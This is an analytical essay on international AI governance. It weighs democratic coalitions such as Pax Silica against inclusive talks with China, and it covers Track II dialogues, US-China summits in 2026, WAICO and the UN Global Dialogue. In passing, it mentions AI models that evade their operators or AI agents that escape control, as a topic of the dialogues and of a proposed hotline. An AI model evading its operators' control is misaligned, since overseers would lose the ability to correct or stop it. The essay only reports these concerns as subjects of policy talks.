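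The evidence is strong enough to conclude that AI carried ideology before democracies formed coalitions. It is less clear how much bias remains when developers in other countries build on Chinese models. Some companies removed the bias, and in the Ugandan case the developers' own training material could have contributed to the softer treatment of their government. Still, Wang reports that Chinese models accounted for over half of global token use (the amount of text that models process) in February 2026, so even a partial effect would reach many people.

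This doesn't mean that an alliance is the remedy. The Ugandan developers who chose a Chinese model were outside every coalition that might have protected them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise*, a Western analysis of the T-10 and T-12 plans, objects that a club of ten or twelve rich democracies leaves out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where China's influence will actually grow or shrink. A cheap, open and uncensored model would probably help Uganda more than another declaration in Washington.

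American models carry values too, and Abecassis and colleagues fear that American developers' choices will shape every product built on their systems. Censorship also has little to do with the dangers that worry Xiao most. A model that evades questions about Tiananmen may or may not help someone plan a cyberattack. Democracies may have good reason to keep Chinese censorship out of their schools and newspapers and still need an agreement with Beijing about biological weapons.

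### Agreeing first and admitting others later

Supporters can accept that everyone should eventually follow the same rules and still want to start with a small group. Zhu and Su concede that a small group can agree on a text sooner. That text may then spread, as the OECD's principles did through the G20. Amodei relies on this reasoning when he writes that the coalition he proposes would grow step by step.

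In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) answers Amodei by name. He accepts Amodei's account of the dangers and his call for binding tests, but argues that a closed group can't manage those dangers. He says inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including countries the members distrust, and governments are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in making. He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed. Ryan would rather follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which rivals built together. He admits that inspection may prove much harder for AI, as it did for biological weapons, where negotiations collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected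 the draft.

Both sides can cite the history of the nuclear treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it during the Cold War, which supports Sun's view that the owners of the dangerous systems must take part from the start. But China did not join until 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect, so a major power can join late and accept rules that others wrote.

The conditions for joining matter more. China could join a technical agreement on testing without changing its form of government, but to join Amodei's coalition it would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. In January he even considered the view that no country can accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Vietnam or the Gulf monarchies may be able to join later if they reform, but the present Chinese leadership has almost no prospect of doing so. Bengio's 2023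 plan avoids most of this difficulty by including non-democracies in setting safety standards from the beginning, while keeping them out of the laboratories.

### Negotiating from strength

A democratic AI coalition can still talk to China. The Hoover Institution has published an agenda with three overlapping circles of cooperation: allies who defend one another, countries that produce advanced AI, and everyone worried about the risks. China would seem to fit in either of the last two. Supporters add that Beijing will take talks more seriously if it is behind in AI.

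Amodei also wants democracies to take the lead first so that they have time to build AI more carefully. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on while democracies waited and nobody could enforce a deal. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that denying it chips for a few years would give democracies the time they need.

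The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the plan for reasons that do not depend on one's view of China. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which names both Amodei and RAND, he calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses humans across the board. If a democracy wins the race by building such a system before it can control it, it loses along with everyone else. Tegmark also describes a split among people who work on AI safety. One camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believes somebody will build it anyway.

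Amodei's buffer is a partial reply, since it is meant to allow time to work on the control problem, but how much time it would allow is doubtful. In a policy paper, Anthropic puts Huawei's total computing capacity at four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, yet concedes that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier. The company attributes this to smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and the copying of American models, and wants tighter controls. A sceptic could instead conclude that an enormous lead in chips yields only a modest lead in AI.

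The lead is also hard to use in a negotiation, because it gives democracies leverage only if they might trade it away. In Amodei's account, the lead protects democracies from conquest, so they could hardly give it up, and Beijing would have little reason to expect them to. Chinese officials who read the 2024 essay would see that the bargain requires China to stop competing. A critic in Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". That is a little unfair, because he lists democracies as a threat too and admits that safeguards in some of them are eroding. But this admission makes it harder to ask the rest of the world to trust a coalition with military predominance.

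Events in 2026 have narrowed this disagreement. Anthropic now says the world should have the option of a pause, and that a real one would require companies in the United States and China to stop together under rules that each could check, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. In July, Amodei joined more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies in asking Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development, The AI Daily Brief reported. Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would go further. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition together that would restrict the largest training runs and verify that both sides comply. Amodei and these critics still disagree mainly about the order of events. He would restrict China's chips before and during any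 talks, while CISS's authors think the restrictions are a large part of why talks fail. Neither side has shown how Beijing would respond to the other's approach.

### Whose interests inclusiveness serves

Supporters also question why Beijing wants every country included. The Strategist quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks China calls for openness because it still needs foreign models, chips, talent and research. The article argues that Xi's warning against stretching national security too far is an attack on American restrictions, and an odd one from a government that treats its own data and rare earths as security matters.

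Others see a longer-term plan. In *Recent summit in China should serve as a warning to the West*, written for the George W. Bush Institute, Khrestin (2025) connects China's talk of sovereign equality with "digital sovereignty", the claim that a state may control information at home without regard to democratic norms. Wang cites the action plan that China and African governments agreed for 2025 to 2027. The signatories oppose "ideology-based bloc confrontation", but the African side also promises China firm support on its "core interests", so Beijing evidently accepts loyalty as a condition of partnership.

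Wang's claim that China shuns agreements made outside its preferred forums is weaker. She cites its absence from the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024. But only the Council's members, the EU and countries that had helped draft the treaty could join at that point, and China had not helped draft it. China did decline to endorse a text on military AI in Seoul that month. Both China and the United States stayed out of another declaration, made at a later summit in Spain in early 2026.

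Self-interest is a poor test of China's proposals, as it was of the OECD's principles. Ryan, who has no evident stake in Beijing's success, concludes from thinking about inspections and epidemics that rules need wide participation. Governments can accept that argument without adopting China's view of sovereignty, and they could insist on protections for free expression that Chinese proposals leave out.

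## What the record shows about exclusion, dialogue and the Chinese alternative

Events since 2023 allow a partial test of both cases. They provide evidence on how far coalitions have shut China out, what talking to China has produced, and whether Beijing's alternative is as open as it sounds.

### Where China takes part and where it doesn't

China has signed many of the general statements on AI that other governments have proposed. At a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain had invited China over the objections of Liz Truss, a former prime minister. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and that July the United States supported a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity.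 At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

Consensus can hide disagreement. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, points out that the July resolution ties AI to national sovereignty, and treats the resolution as part of a Chinese effort to win support for state control of technology. The signatures are still evidence against the claim that democracies have split AI governance into two camps, but only weak evidence, because none of the texts is binding.

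China had no institute to send when the international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024. Its own association launched three months later, so the lack of an institute no longer explains why China is still not a member. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call its exclusion unfortunate, although they want the United States to keep its export controls out of any talks with Beijing.

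Companies have made similar exclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations defend themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. He had a reason, since attackers could also use the model to find flaws. But this leaves one of the two leading AI powers out of important defensive work, which is what Xiao fears. American allies fared only somewhat better. Even after the partial reversal of Washington's June 2026 order, the government restricted the newer Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

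Pax Silica excludes China by design, so the question is why its members belong. Ten partners joined at a Washington summit in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Five are in Latin America: Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina. The others are the EU, its members Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan, like Qatar and the Emirates, has no competitive national elections. Taiwan, a democracy that makes most of the world's leading chips, endorsed Pax Silica's principles only through a separate statement.

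On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three logistics projects worth $1 million to $50 million each. It plans to build a platform that checks where chips and critical minerals come from and speeds up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The June summit also produced the AI Opportunity statement, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a shared "pro-growth approach to AI". Neither the platform nor the statement depends on how a government came to power.

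Meanwhile, the values-based groups were losing support. Basu notes that around the start of 2026 the Trump administration withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. At their June summit in Évian, the G7 leaders left their own Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code for AI developers, out of their final texts.

On 16 November, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the AI supply-chain declaration that the United States had just signed with nine partners. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. "Closed" fairly describes a supply-chain group built to rely less on China, but "ideological" does not.

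The evidence therefore strongly supports CISS's claim of exclusion in safety testing and chips, but gives much less support to the idea that democratic values are the cause. On the question of general principles, supporters of the alliances have the stronger case.

### Seven years of unofficial talks

CISS and Brookings began their Track II dialogue in Beijing in October 2019, together with the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They met again in Munich in February 2020 and online that October, and kept everything confidential until December. John Allen, who led the American side, listed four subjects in his half of Fu and Allen's joint article:

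- whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
- how to keep an attack proportionate and under human oversight;
- whether to restrict the data used to train military systems;
- what the two countries should do to build international norms.

Both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons must comply with international law, especially the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. They agreed that people should keep appropriate oversight or control of such weapons. They also agreed to keep talking. Allen added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

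The two sides left the harder subjects unresolved. Neither Fu nor Allen reported a shared list of forbidden targets or forbidden training data, and nobody has said how much human control is "appropriate," which makes the term easy to accept. Fu reported that the Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that commanders would know where a human had to step in. Allen did not mention this proposal.

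This is partly why the two teams have spent time on glossaries. At the fourteenth round, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, more than 40 participants tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS. An engineer may use the phrase for a model that evades its operators, and a military officer for a weapon that has stopped responding to orders. Governments that confuse the two could agree on a text and later find that they had promised different things. The agenda had moved well beyond battlefield weapons, and participants also discussed how to grade AI risks, the misuse of AI by non-state groups, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security.

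The China-Europe dialogues of 2024 and 2025 relied more on scenarios. In one, a military system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a hostile one, and the countries involved have no standard way of contacting each other. In another, an AI-enabled land weapon causes unintended harm, raising the question of whether the algorithm, the operator or the officers overseeing the decision are to blame. The experts recommended starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and exchanging information promptly about vulnerabilities and incidents. They also wanted militaries to slow down some AI-assisted decisions so that a person has time to think.

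CISS's published summary of those four rounds reports few results. The participants consistently agreed that the risks were urgent and that dialogue should continue. The summary mentions unspecified differences between the Chinese and the Europeans, and includes no measure that a government has adopted. CISS has since held a fifth round.

Ryan Hass and David Edelman, who have both taken part in the Brookings talks, make modest claims for them. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast they recorded at a UN conference, Edelman says the two governments don't trust each other, so the dialogue has depended on mutual interest to keep going. He thinks officials value Track II because they lack the time for long studies and can deny any connection with an idea that fails. Hass says some meetings seemed to make no progress. Both men have an interest in showing the talks are worthwhile, so their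 caution is fairly persuasive.

### The official talks

The two governments' first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, and Hass calls it "shambolic". MacCarthy and Schonander write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into trade and politics. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, rather like earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel on AI risk.

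Six months later, Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which is the best-known result of official contact on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander say it was never a formal agreement, and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each government stated a policy it already favoured. The statement still has some value because reversing it would embarrass either government, but no one can inspect a launch system to check whether they are complying.

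There was no further official AI dialogue until 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to start one in Beijing in May, and trade negotiators took over much of the work, as Fudan University reported. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side at talks in mid-September. The teams discussed AI during trade consultations that month, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

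At the Washington summit that followed, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

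Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be progress, because China's exclusion matters most in testing. A week later, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

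Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is an American account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" operations, and a rule about major operations would leave out most drones and air defences.

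Before the September summit, Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements were probably out of reach. He wanted each country to improve its own safety work while learning from the other's, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". By that standard, an exchange of testing methods would be a success. His Carnegie colleague Jeffrey Prescott criticized Trump's lavish reception for Xi more harshly, and thought people might remember that summit as a "fatal blunder" at which ceremony replaced action.

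### What the unofficial talks caused

The published accounts do not show that the Track II dialogue contributed to the presidents' statement in 2024 or Bessent's announcement in 2026, although both followed the experts' agreement on human control in 2020. A Pentagon directive from 2012, before the dialogue began, already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The dialogue may still have helped Chinese officials accept similar language, or helped each side see that the other would accept it.

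It is also unclear whether Xiao influenced the decision to create an incident channel. In an essay for Foreign Policy on 31 August 2026, she proposed emergency contact points between government agencies, which might grow into a full crisis channel. Less than a month later, the governments agreed to create a channel. But Xiao wrote after they had decided to hold talks, and American analysts had proposed similar mechanisms in the meantime. She may have reinforced an idea that officials already had.

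Anthropic's announcement about Mythos is a more obvious cause of the decision to start talking again. MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point because it showed both governments how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do. The choice of trade negotiators also suggests that officials used whichever channel was working rather than simply taking over what the security experts had built.

The unofficial talks deserve more credit for keeping the two sides in contact. CISS and Brookings held their fourteenth round during the two-year gap in official meetings. By then they had discussed misuse by non-state actors and loss of control, both of which later came up between the governments. Bessent's proposed hotline was partly about AI agents that escape control, according to the newspaper 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("China and US to Resume AI Safety Dialogue in Shenzhen").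 But Xiao herself writes that experts have already covered much of the technical ground, so the main obstacles to progress are political.

CISS is right that talking to China can produce results, though they have been small so far and Track II's share in them is uncertain. The record gives less support to its claim that exclusion and security language prevent cooperation. Xiao advised against new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and the presidents still met three days later. Supporters cannot claim the meeting as proof that pressure works, either. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips they were still allowed to import, which suggests that restrictions give Washington little to bargain with.

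### Whether the alternative is more inclusive

China has promised wide participation since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that also stresses sovereignty. Its main attempt to build an institution is the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but two months later 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times puts the number of China's new partners at 28, mainly from the Global South.

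That gives WAICO slightly more founders than Pax Silica has signatories, but fewer than the 35 countries behind the AI Opportunity statement or the 44 members of the OECD's combined AI body, though joining an organisation is a bigger commitment for a government than endorsing a statement. WAICO includes countries that the rich democracies' groups have mostly left out. It does not bring China and the United States together, a step Sun considers essential.

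WAICO's rules matter more than its size. A large body whose host sets the agenda could be less open than a small one where every member can block a decision. On membership alone, the evidence that WAICO is more inclusive is weak. In May, Basu found its functions unclear. He expects China to use it to settle a common position among friendly governments and then take it to the UN. Zhu and Su accused the United States of much the same thing. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica.

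The UN has a much better claim. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also sent people. No democratic AI coalition has participation nearly that broad. China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, but the dialogue isn't a Chinese project. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia.

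The United States also attended, but it sent a White House adviser to speak and no senior minister. The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs but no rules. A 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, presented its first report, which made no policy recommendations because the panel's chairs feared these would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

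The consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, also exposed a difficulty for CISS. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Governments of poorer countries have good reasons to put capacity-building first, but Fu and her colleagues recommend the UN partly because AI's gravest dangers cross borders, and most governments there appear to consider capacity-building more urgent than those dangers.

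Military AI is a clearer test because China took part in the talks from the beginning. In February 2023, both China and the United States endorsed the call to action from the Dutch summit that Zhu and Su criticised a month later. At the third summit in the series, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

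Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, had told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control and that rules should rest on broad consensus. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave three reasons why China still refused to sign the declaration: its wording was vague, it might lock in Western advantages, and China needed room to develop its own military AI while catching up. Jin thought the United States did not sign because it wanted to protect its lead and preferred to make rules in small circles of allies. The preference for small circles does not explain this well, because several of those allies signed without the United States.

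Jin's remaining reasons apply to both powers. Neither can check whether the other is obeying a rule about secret weapons, and each fears that it would comply while its rival cheated. Neither an invitation nor shared democratic values would help solve that problem. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi accepted human involvement in military decisions nine months later, at a bilateral meeting. This supports Sun's plan of starting with the states that own the dangerous systems, and gives little support to the hope that the UN or an alliance of democracies could have secured this first.
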